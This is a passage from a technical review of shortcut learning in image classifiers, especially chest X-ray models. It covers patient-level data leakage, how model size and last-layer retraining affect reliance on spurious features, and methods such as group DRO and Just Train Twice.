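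An X-ray contains more than enough detail to single out one patient among thousands, so a network could feasibly memorise the untreated pneumothorax cases. The experiment doesn't show that disease classifiers do this, because the researchers trained their networks specifically to tell people apart. Training a disease classifier favours learning such details only once the remaining errors matter, and early stopping may end training before then.

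A patient's identity also doesn't fully determine the label, because the same patient may have one X-ray with a collapsed lung and a later one without. To fit both, the network would need details of the particular image, such as the patient's posture or the position of a cable, as well as details of the patient.

### When one patient's images fall on both sides of the split

Memorised details don't normally help on test images unless the test set includes other images of patients from the training set, an error known as data leakage. The network can then recognise a patient and repeat the label it learned in training, which makes memorisation look like diagnostic skill.

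Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how large this effect can be. An MRI scan consists of many slices through the head. Several published studies had split these slices randomly between the training and test sets, so most people had slices in both. The researchers randomly labelled 200 people "Alzheimer's disease" or "healthy" and trained three networks to predict the labels.

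When all of a person's slices were on the same side of the train-test split, test accuracy was between 49% and 53%, as it should be for meaningless labels. When the data were split by slice, it was between 94% and 96%. With the true diagnoses of Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, splitting by slice raised test accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points, depending on the network and the dataset.

In Zhang's random-label experiment, test accuracy fell to chance, which exposed the memorisation, but here the faulty split hid it. The effect is probably smaller for chest X-rays, because two X-rays taken months apart are much less alike than neighbouring slices of one scan. This splitting error is common in brain imaging. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all its criteria for credible results, and that leakage was the most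 powerful recurring source of inflated scores.

Health records can identify patients just as well as anatomy. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examined a dataset that combines 29,083 chest X-rays with 11 values from each patient's health record. Each patient's values and disease labels were identical across all of their X-rays, even those from admissions years apart. Patients rarely shared the same combination of values, so a model that memorised the combinations could look up the label without using the X-ray.

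Leakage also makes shortcuts harder to detect. Suppose the same untreated patients appear in both the training and validation sets. A network that has memorised them will also do well on their validation images, so its error rate on untreated cases will look low. Early stopping would then favour the version of the network that had memorised the most patients, and the developer might conclude that it had learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

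ChestX-ray14 averages 3.6 images per patient, so a random split by image would put many patients in both the training and test sets, as *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks* (2018) warns. An audit in *CLARiTy* (2025) found no such overlap in the official split, and no exact duplicates among the 112,120 images.

However, a higher score on a different split does not prove leakage. The 2018 paper reported higher scores on random splits of ChestX-ray14 than on the official split, even though the random splits also kept all of a patient's images on one side. The average AUC on one of them was 0.841. The official training and test images evidently differ in other ways. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports a similar limitation in its own comparison of splits by image and by patient. Changing the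 split also changes which images the model trains on, so the difference in score does not measure patient recognition alone.

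## Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts

A network needs spare capacity to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut, so larger networks might rely on shortcuts more. Sagawa and colleagues found this in their experiments when training gave rare groups extra weight. Under standard training, networks of every size performed poorly on the worst group. Developers of medical classifiers seldom have the group labels needed for reweighting, so the effect of size under standard training is usually more relevant to them.

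### Depth, width and pretraining

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used only standard training and tested a much wider range of networks. They trained ResNet, VGG and MobileNet image networks and versions of the language model BERT. They varied depth (the number of layers) in some series and width (the number of features per layer) in others. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on a large general dataset.

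The tasks included Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, one on hair colour and one on detecting lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. Examples that did not fit the shortcut were rare, with 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 in CelebA.

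Larger networks never had a clearly higher worst-group error:

| Starting weights | Waterbirds and MultiNLI | The two CelebA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Size made almost no difference | Size made almost no difference |
| Pretrained | Worst-group error fell as size grew | Size made almost no difference |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than that of a pretrained 18-layer ResNet. Pham and colleagues therefore advise developers who lack group labels to use larger pretrained models.

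The advice is reasonable, but the benefit may not come from size itself. A larger pretrained network has more parameters, and it has probably also learned better features from its pretraining data. When the networks started from random weights, they differed only in the number of parameters, and the benefit disappeared.

Not getting worse is also a low bar for the larger networks, because worst-group accuracy was already poor. With standard training, it was 39% on Waterbirds and 58% on CelebA hair colour. An earlier study had reached 85% and 88% with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

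Pham and colleagues trained most of their networks until training accuracy was at or close to 100%, so they were mostly comparing large networks with larger ones. The exception was a set of runs that copied Sagawa's designs, starting with very narrow models, but used standard training. In these runs, worst-group error on Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour fell somewhat as the models grew, then levelled off near 50%. Without reweighting, the narrow models also relied on the shortcut, so they had no advantage over larger ones.

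### How a penalty on the weights can create a shortcut

A small model can sometimes ignore a spurious correlation without reweighting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed such a case and worked out how the result changes when the weights are penalised or the model is much larger.

Each example in their analysis has a core part x and a spurious part y, such as a boat and the blue water behind it. The label g is a number that depends only on x, plus some random noise. Because y is correlated with x, it is also correlated with the label. To measure how much a trained model f relies on y, they combine the y of one example with the core part x̃ of an unrelated one:

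C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g),

where g is the label of the example that y came from. If the model ignores y, C is zero.

When a linear model has more training examples than weights and no penalty, its C is zero on average. Least squares recovers the true weights apart from errors caused by label noise, and the true weight on y is zero.

A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, changes the result because the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated inputs than when it is all on one. For example, the sum of squares is 1 for a single weight of 1, but only 0.5 for two weights of 0.5.

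The effect is easy to calculate when x and y are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the label equals x. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength τ, the weights are

w_x = (1 + τ − ρ²) / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²)

w_y = ρτ / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²),

and C = ρw_y. For a correlation of 0.8, this gives:

| Penalty τ | Weight on the core part | Weight on the spurious part | C |
|---|---|---|---|
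| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

C eventually falls because a heavy penalty shrinks every prediction towards zero. Relative to the core weight, the spurious weight keeps growing.

Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest loss on validation data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough training examples and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, this penalty falls in the range where C is above zero and still rising. The spurious part helps the model when data are limited, as long as the new images come from the same source. A developer who tunes the penalty on images from the training hospital would therefore tend to get a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

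### Why more parameters may stop mattering

The same paper shows that a very large model behaves as if it had a penalty even when it has none. The proof concerns a random-features model, which passes the inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the weights after it. Suppose there are 2d inputs, n training examples and p trained weights, with p much larger than n. The model then makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with the penalty

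λ_eff = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²).

Here λ is the penalty the developer set. The fixed layer applies a nonlinear function to its outputs, μ₁ measures the linear part of that function, and μ̃ measures the rest.

If λ is zero, the first term remains, so the large model relies on the spurious part, while a small linear model would not. With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and tanh, a common S-shaped function, the effective penalty was about 0.05 and the model clearly relied on the spurious part. With a function much closer to linear, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and this reliance nearly vanished. Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also still relied on the colour or background when the penalty was close to zero.

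The number of parameters p appears only in the second term. Once a model is large enough for the theorem to apply, adding parameters can't increase the effective penalty, and without an explicit penalty, adding them makes no difference. This fits the finding by Pham and colleagues that size hardly mattered for networks with random starting weights. The fit is only suggestive, because the theorem covers regression with one trained layer, and they trained deep classifiers.

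The effect of capacity on shortcut reliance depends on the setting. In the setting the theory covers, penalizing the weights reduces capacity but increases reliance on the shortcut. But in Sagawa's reweighted experiments, a strong penalty reduced the worst-group error of large models.

### When the small model has an advantage

These results agree once we ask what the small model would have learned. Adding capacity can only make a model worse if the smaller one had avoided the shortcut, and that happened in only some of the settings:

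| Setting | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, reweighted training (Sagawa and colleagues) | Fairly low worst-group error | High worst-group error |
| Regression in which only the core part determines the label (Bombari and Mondelli) | No reliance on average | Some reliance |
| Photographs and text, standard training (Pham and colleagues) | High worst-group error | Equally high, or lower with pretraining |

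Medical classifiers probably belong with the last group. The regression theory assumes that the shortcut adds no information about the label beyond the core feature. Labels taken from radiologists' reports often break this assumption, for example when a report mentions a pneumothorax that a drain has already resolved.

A large network can have a high worst-group error even when it has learned the core feature. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argue in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that in certain settings the bias lies mainly in the network's last layer, the classification layer, which turns features into a decision. They therefore corrected networks after training, either by retraining that layer or by moving the decision threshold for each class. With such a correction, larger models could do better both on average and in the worst group.

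Lowering the threshold for pneumothorax would only partly address the drain shortcut. It would catch more untreated patients but also produce more false alarms, many of them in patients who have a drain and no pneumothorax. It would not change the ranking of the images, so the reproduction of CheXNet would still have an AUC of 0.77 on untreated cases.

### Training only the last layer on skewed X-rays

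*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) comes closest among medical studies to varying capacity. It used the same network throughout but changed how much of it could be trained. The data came from 1,296 patients who had developed acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays to decide whether the patient had heart failure, pneumonia or both, so the labels should be better than those that software extracts from reports.

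The researchers created shortcuts by choosing which patients to train on. In one training set, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every patient without it was younger. Other sets linked heart failure in the same way to sex, a body-mass index of at least 30, race or a pacemaker. Among the 111 test patients, heart failure was unrelated to any of these attributes.

They used DenseNet-121 and compared four ways of training it. All began with weights from everyday photographs. Three then continued with X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and one of those also learned to detect pneumonia in the Michigan patients, in data without the skew. The final stage, on the skewed heart-failure data, adjusted either all the layers or only the last one. The test AUCs for heart failure were:

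| Training before the skewed data | Layers trained on the skewed data | Age | Sex | Body mass | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | All | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, two X-ray archives | All | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Photographs, two X-ray archives | Last | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Photographs, two X-ray archives, Michigan pneumonia | Last | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

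The paper's main result is the rise in AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 for the age shortcut. Much of that rise is unrelated to capacity, because the two networks also started from different features. The middle rows of the table give a cleaner comparison, because both networks had the same starting weights and differed only in how many layers were trained on the skewed data. Training only the last layer raised the AUC by 0.07 for age and 0.13 for body mass, but by only 0.01 for sex and pacemakers.

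These gains are uncertain because there were so few test patients. For age, the 95% intervals were 0.59 to 0.82 with all layers trained and 0.67 to 0.87 with only the last layer trained. The researchers tested for a statistically significant difference between the top and bottom rows, but not between the middle ones. All five differences are in the same direction, though, which is some reassurance.

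The researchers also measured how well each network's heart-failure score predicted sex, body mass and age, using AUC. When networks started from the archive-trained weights, training only the last layer lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.79 for sex, from 0.81 to 0.74 for body mass and from 0.79 to 0.77 for age. These restricted networks' predictions still followed the shortcut, but less closely.

### Tuning more of the network

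Jabbour and colleagues then varied the trainable capacity in steps. They took the network that had learned to recognize pneumonia from the Michigan patients and trained only its last layer on the skewed data, then added one block of layers at a time, working back toward the first. Every run started from the same weights. Performance fell as they trained more blocks, as one would expect if the extra capacity helped the network learn the shortcut.

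For some attributes, however, performance rose again when they trained the whole network instead of three blocks. They suspect the whole network needed more time to fit the data, and in one case they examined, it did fit the training set more slowly. If so, a longer run might have removed the improvement, but they did not report one.

Selecting patients to create a skew also changes who is in the training set. To avoid this, the researchers made an artificial shortcut by smoothing all the X-rays with a filter whose strength depended on the diagnosis. They varied how easy it was for a network to tell the two filter strengths apart. The AUCs below are for networks that had already trained on the two X-ray archives:

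| How easily a network can recognise the filter (AUC) | All layers trained | Last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.98) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Moderate (0.85) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Difficult (0.73) | 0.83 | 0.78 |

A network trained on unskewed data had an AUC of 0.82 for heart failure. Limiting the trainable layers helped a little with the two easier shortcuts. With the difficult shortcut, the fully trained network also reached 0.82, even though its predictions were correlated with the filter (AUC 0.81). Training only the last layer weakened that correlation (AUC 0.73) but also lowered the AUC for heart failure.

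### Capacity or starting features

Jabbour and colleagues were surprised that the last layer had enough capacity to detect heart failure but "not enough capacity to overfit to the bias". Capacity can't be the whole explanation if it means the ability to fit arbitrary labels. The last layer has 1,024 weights, one for each feature that the rest of the network produces, and the age-skewed training set had 528 patients. A linear layer with more weights than examples can fit any set of labels if the examples' features are linearly independent, so the last layer alone may well have been able to memorise the training set.

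The study also can't test whether large networks keep a shortcut by memorising its exceptions, because the training set had none. The attribute matched the diagnosis in every training image.

A more likely explanation is that a network can easily use a shortcut only if the shortcut is easy to extract from its features. Training all the layers lets the network learn new features for age or sex, whereas training only the last layer limits it to existing features, which it learned on tasks where those attributes were less useful.

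One of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers kept only the last layer trainable and varied how strongly the filter was linked to pneumonia in the earlier training. The method kept most of its advantage when the link was weak, but when the link was strong and the filter was easy or moderately easy to recognise, its AUC fell close to that of the network trained on the skewed data from start to finish. The last layer's capacity had not changed, but its input features now included the filter.

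This may also explain why the COVID-19 detectors built by DeGrave's and Ben Ahmed's teams relied on shortcuts even though their features were fixed. Both teams used features learned from photographs, which probably include enough information on contrast and sharpness to tell one source of X-rays from another.

Even pretraining on X-ray archives did not give Jabbour and colleagues neutral features. Nearly all of the 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were significantly correlated with age, so training a network on those labels encourages it to learn age too. This may explain the further improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 after training on the Michigan pneumonia cases, although the researchers stress that the Michigan patients were sicker than those in the archives.

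The network was also trained on pneumonia and heart failure together, which gave it the same extra pneumonia data but left every layer free to change. The last-layer method did better than this joint training for five of eight shortcuts, including age (0.84 against 0.76). The two methods tied for race, and joint training did slightly better for pacemakers and the difficult filter. This suggests that the extra data alone did not produce the benefit, and that for some shortcuts it mattered whether the skewed labels could reshape the features.

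### Small and large networks at other hospitals

Other studies compared whole networks of different sizes on X-rays. They mostly measured how well the networks performed at another hospital, which can reflect shortcuts but also differences in patients and labels.

The closest comparison on ChestX-ray14 is by Mashhaditafreshi, Tariq and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They chose DenseNet-121, with 7.0 million trainable parameters, and InceptionResNetV2, with 54.3 million, in order to test whether complexity affects external performance. Both networks learned to detect the same five findings. The external test used 5,159 images from MIMIC-CXR. Averaging the published AUCs over the five findings gives:

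| Training data | DenseNet-121, internal | DenseNet-121, external | InceptionResNetV2, internal | InceptionResNetV2, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

InceptionResNetV2 had nearly eight times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, but their scores were almost the same. Changing the training data had a much larger effect. For networks trained on ChestX-ray14, the average score fell on external images by 0.15 for DenseNet-121 and 0.16 for InceptionResNetV2. The difference between these drops is too small to interpret without repeated runs, and the external images came from only 293 patients.

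This is good evidence against a large effect of size on external performance, at least between these two designs. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because both networks could rely on the same shortcut to the same extent and so lose the same amount of performance. When a radiologist reviewed errors on enlarged hearts, both models seemed to associate pacemakers with the condition, but the researchers did not measure how strongly. The two networks also differed in design and received images of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of parameters.

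The audit by Rafferty and Rajan makes it possible to compare networks of the same family. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-B is a larger version of ConvNeXt-S, a more recent convolutional design. They trained each network on one of four archives and tested it on the other three, which gives twelve external tests per network:

| Pair | Average external AUC, smaller network | Average external AUC, larger network | Tests in which the larger network did better |
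|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 5 of 12 |
| ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 6 of 12, with 2 ties |

Neither size has a consistent advantage, though the results vary so much that they could hide a moderate effect. After training on CheXpert, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-50 by 0.29 on PadChest, but after training on ChestX-ray14, it lost by 0.16 on MIMIC-CXR. Each network was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the effect of depth can't be separated from chance.

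Rafferty and Rajan also kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. This early stopping may have left the larger networks with plenty of unused capacity. If none of them had begun to memorise the exceptions, comparing their sizes could not show how memorisation affects reliance on shortcuts.

### Network depth and COVID-19

In *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning*, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020) attributed worse results to a larger network. They compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on 447 X-rays from a hospital in Turin and added images from public collections. In one experiment, the extra negative images came from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, so the source of an image was a strong shortcut.

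On test images from the same two sources, the diagnostic odds ratio fell from 122.67 with ResNet-18 to 73.35 with ResNet-50. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. Tartaglione and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign of overfitting and recommend a small network for datasets this small.

The evidence for this is thin. Both networks had an AUC of 0.97. The odds ratio fell because the share of COVID-19 cases detected at one fixed cut-off fell from 88% to 81%. The ratio exaggerates such changes when a classifier is nearly perfect. In another experiment by the same researchers, with a different training set but the same two sources of test images, the odds ratio rose from 24.38 with ResNet-18 to 112.57 with ResNet-50, while the AUC barely changed.

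The fall also occurred on images in which the source shortcut still worked, so it isn't evidence that the deeper network relied more on the shortcut. The results on Turin images alone are more informative, because the source of those images couldn't help predict the diagnosis. ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.66 and correctly cleared only 24% of the patients without COVID-19, while ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.64 and correctly cleared 29%. Both networks had apparently learned to classify Turin images as positive, and depth made little difference.

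The researchers also tested a smaller network, with only eight convolutional layers. Trained and tested on Turin images, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative patients) of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for a ResNet-18 pretrained on pneumonia images. They concluded that networks smaller than ResNet-18 brought no real advantage, much as DeGrave's team found with AlexNet.

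### Large ensembles and pretrained models

Some very large systems have done well at a second hospital. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested the ten best available entries from a public competition on CheXpert, each an ensemble of 8 to 32 networks, on 420 images from ChestX-ray14 without further training. The entries had an average AUC of 0.897 over five findings. At the radiologists' false-alarm rates, their average sensitivity was higher than the radiologists' for four of the findings and slightly lower for consolidation.

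The result shows that the performance of a system with many parameters does not necessarily drop sharply at a new hospital. The study had no small models for comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether size caused the success. An ensemble also differs from a single large network. Averaging predictions reduces errors that differ between members, but if all the members learned the same shortcut, the ensemble will use it too.

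Rajpurkar and colleagues say that their heatmaps show the model using clinically relevant information "and not confounders". Heatmaps cannot establish this, and these came from a single baseline model, not from the ten ensembles. The five findings did not include pneumothorax, and the researchers did not score patients with drains or pacemakers separately.

Pretraining may be a weak reason to favour large models. The gains Pham reported on Waterbirds and MultiNLI did not extend to CelebA, and pretraining on photographs may help less with medical images. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maithra Raghu and colleagues in which such pretraining brought no improvement over random starting weights for diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

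Pretraining on X-rays and their reports doesn't reliably prevent shortcut learning. Five of the six image-and-text models that Sourget's team tested were better at detecting pneumothorax when the patient had a chest drain. The models differed in training data as well as size, so the results don't show whether larger models rely less on the drain.

### The untested prediction about training errors

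No published study appears to have varied network size on ChestX-ray14 while measuring reliance on a shortcut. There also appears to be no published report of how well a disease classifier fits the exceptions to a shortcut in its training set, such as pneumothorax patients without chest drains.

A researcher could test whether memorisation explains why a classifier misses pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain. The NEATX labels already mark drains in 3,543 pneumothorax images, so the researcher could run a trained classifier on the training images that have these labels and compare its errors on patients with and without a drain. If the classifier missed many of the patients without a drain, it had not memorised them, and memorisation could not explain why it also missed new ones. If it detected nearly all of them but missed many new ones, memorisation would be a plausible explanation,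 though wrong labels could produce the same pattern.

Varying the width of the network would then help separate the possibilities. If the memorisation account is right, wider networks should fit more of the untreated training patients without detecting more of the new ones. A narrow network should also do better than a wide one on new untreated patients, on this account, if training gives such patients extra weight. The results on photographs suggest that the narrow network would do no better with standard training.

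## What changing the data, the training or the last layer shows

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Few studies of these methods measure capacity, but their results can still help test the memorisation account because it predicts which methods should fail. If a large network keeps a shortcut because it has memorised the exceptions, giving them more weight should help little unless something also stops the network from fitting every image. If memorising has kept the network from learning to recognise the disease, changing only the last layer or the final score should also help little.

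### Discarding images and reweighting them

At the start of training, reweighting the loss balances the groups as well as discarding aligned images does, but it can lose its effect later. The reweighted loss is a sum of terms w_g L_g, where w_g is a group's weight and L_g its loss, so the weights stop mattering once every L_g is zero. Suppose an exception has a weight of 50 and the network's error on it has fallen to 0.001. Its influence on training is then 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an unweighted image when the network is still guessing.

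This fits the earlier result that large models did well on CelebA after discarding but badly after reweighting. If memorisation is the reason, reweighting should work again when a penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting everything. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this combination. They sampled the groups equally often and chose the penalty and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list results for discarding on the same datasets:

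| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Reweighting, with limited fitting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Discarding aligned examples | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |

The last row comes from different experiments, so differences of a few points mean little. On the photographs, reweighting does nearly as well as discarding examples, as the memorisation account predicts. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, neither method helps much. Discarding examples to balance its six groups leaves about 9,100 of 206,175, and reweighting seems to have overemphasised the rarest group and harmed performance on the others.

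### Group DRO needs a limit on fitting

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, has the objective

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, each group has an influence q_g. The algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the influences to add up to 1. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence over the next changes to the network.

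Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training under three conditions. They first trained ResNet50 networks to convergence with the usual penalty on the weights. They then raised the penalty by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopped training after a small number of passes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training and test images:

| | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
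|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Usual penalty, test | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty, training | 35.7% | 97.5% | 40.4% | 93.4% |
| Strong penalty, test | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping, training | 7.1% | 74.2% | 14.2% | 85.1% |
| Early stopping, test | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The CelebA results match the prediction closely. Group DRO made no difference when the network could fit every image, but more than doubled worst-group accuracy when it could not. The Waterbirds results match less closely. The paper describes group DRO as no improvement when the training loss vanishes, yet it scored 17 points higher than standard training there. Such a gap is possible because two networks can both reach zero training error and still have learned different things.

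With standard training, the network did worse on new exceptions when the researchers limited how closely it could fit the training data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. The unrestricted network evidently learned something about the birds as well as details peculiar to each photograph, because memorizing those details alone should not have helped it with new exceptions. Restricting capacity may therefore increase the harm from a shortcut when a medical developer has no group labels.

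Even with the strong penalty, group DRO overfit the smallest group. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for that group and 1.0 for the largest. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

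### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by using a network's mistakes to find likely exceptions to the shortcut. They train a first network briefly and collect the training images it gets wrong. They then train a second network on all the images, including several copies of each misclassified one.

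The method depends on keeping the first network from fitting the exceptions, because a network that classifies every training image correctly leaves an empty error set. On Waterbirds, the second network's accuracy on the worst group was highest when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data, and lower when the first had trained for far fewer or far more. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the error set, which contained 87.5% of them.

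| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

These results support the idea that a network learns the shortcut first and fits the exceptions later, but they don't show how it fits them. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the choice of individual images hardly mattered.

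The method still needs group labels for the validation images. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the standard networks in the table. Choosing by the average typically favoured weaker penalties and longer training, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy may choose settings that let a network fit its exceptions.

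Wrong labels would cause another problem on ChestX-ray14. A briefly trained network that relies on chest drains would miss many untreated patients with a pneumothorax. It would also disagree with the label on many undrained images that are labelled as pneumothorax but show no collapsed lung. The second round of training would emphasise both groups.

### Separating the disease from the shortcut inside the network

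Other methods try to remove the shortcut from the network's internal features. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several of these methods on CheXpert in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They selected training images so that pleural effusion coincided with one sex in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on images with no such link and on images with the link reversed.

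Their ResNet18 compressed each X-ray into four numbers, two to predict the effusion and two to predict sex. The disentangling methods penalise any statistical dependence between the two pairs, measured for example by distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. The adversarial method uses all four numbers for the disease. A second classifier is trained to predict sex from them, and the rest of the network is trained to make that classifier fail. For comparison, the researchers also rebalanced the data by showing the exceptions more often.

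| Method | AUC, no link with sex | AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of predicting sex from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing and the adversarial method left sex about equally readable, but their AUCs differed by 0.20 when the link was reversed. Here too, how well a model encoded sex was a poor guide to how much it used it. Disentangling added almost nothing to rebalancing on the X-rays. It added more on retinal scans with an artificial filter as the shortcut, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.74 for standard training, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and disentangling by distance correlation.

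The success of rebalancing may not contradict the memorisation account. Showing exceptions more often is a form of reweighting, and a network with millions of parameters could have memorised the repeated images. But Müller and Berens kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which may have come before much memorising, and they did not report errors on the training exceptions. The result shows that rebalancing can work in a medical network of ordinary size under common training practice, as balanced hospital cohorts did for pneumonia.

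A network may not need to lose the shortcut information to stop relying on it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalised a network's reliance on the shortcut without requiring it to discard the information. They reached ceiling worst-group accuracy on versions of Waterbirds and CheXpert where the shortcut had been a perfect predictor.

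### Retraining the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, replacing its last layer should be enough to correct the weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the standard way, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

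Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These scores are close to group DRO's, even though the method needs group labels only for the held-out images.

The researchers tested what the networks had learned about birds by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained with no exceptions had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. So the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well as the second, but the background in ordinary images overrode what it had learned.

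Much of that knowledge came from pretraining on everyday photographs. Fitting only a new last layer on Waterbirds, with the pretrained features unchanged, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When the network started from random weights, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has far more images, a network without pretraining still reached 85.0%.

A small network trained from scratch on coloured digits shows how the learning of the core feature depends on the exceptions. The label was the digit and the shortcut was its colour:

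| Share of training images in which colour matched the label | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Standard training reached 94.5% accuracy when colour and label were not linked. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, the network had therefore still learned the shapes nearly as well as it could, although it got most images in the worst group wrong. The features themselves got much worse only when there were almost no exceptions to the link.

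One comparison in the paper points more directly to memorisation. The researchers varied whether the exceptions used to fit the new last layer had already helped to train the rest of the network:

| Examples used to train the features | Examples used to retrain the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | New, balanced | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
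| Full training set | Balanced part of the same set | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
| Training set without the rare groups | Balanced part of the training set | 89.9% | 89.0% | 66.5% |

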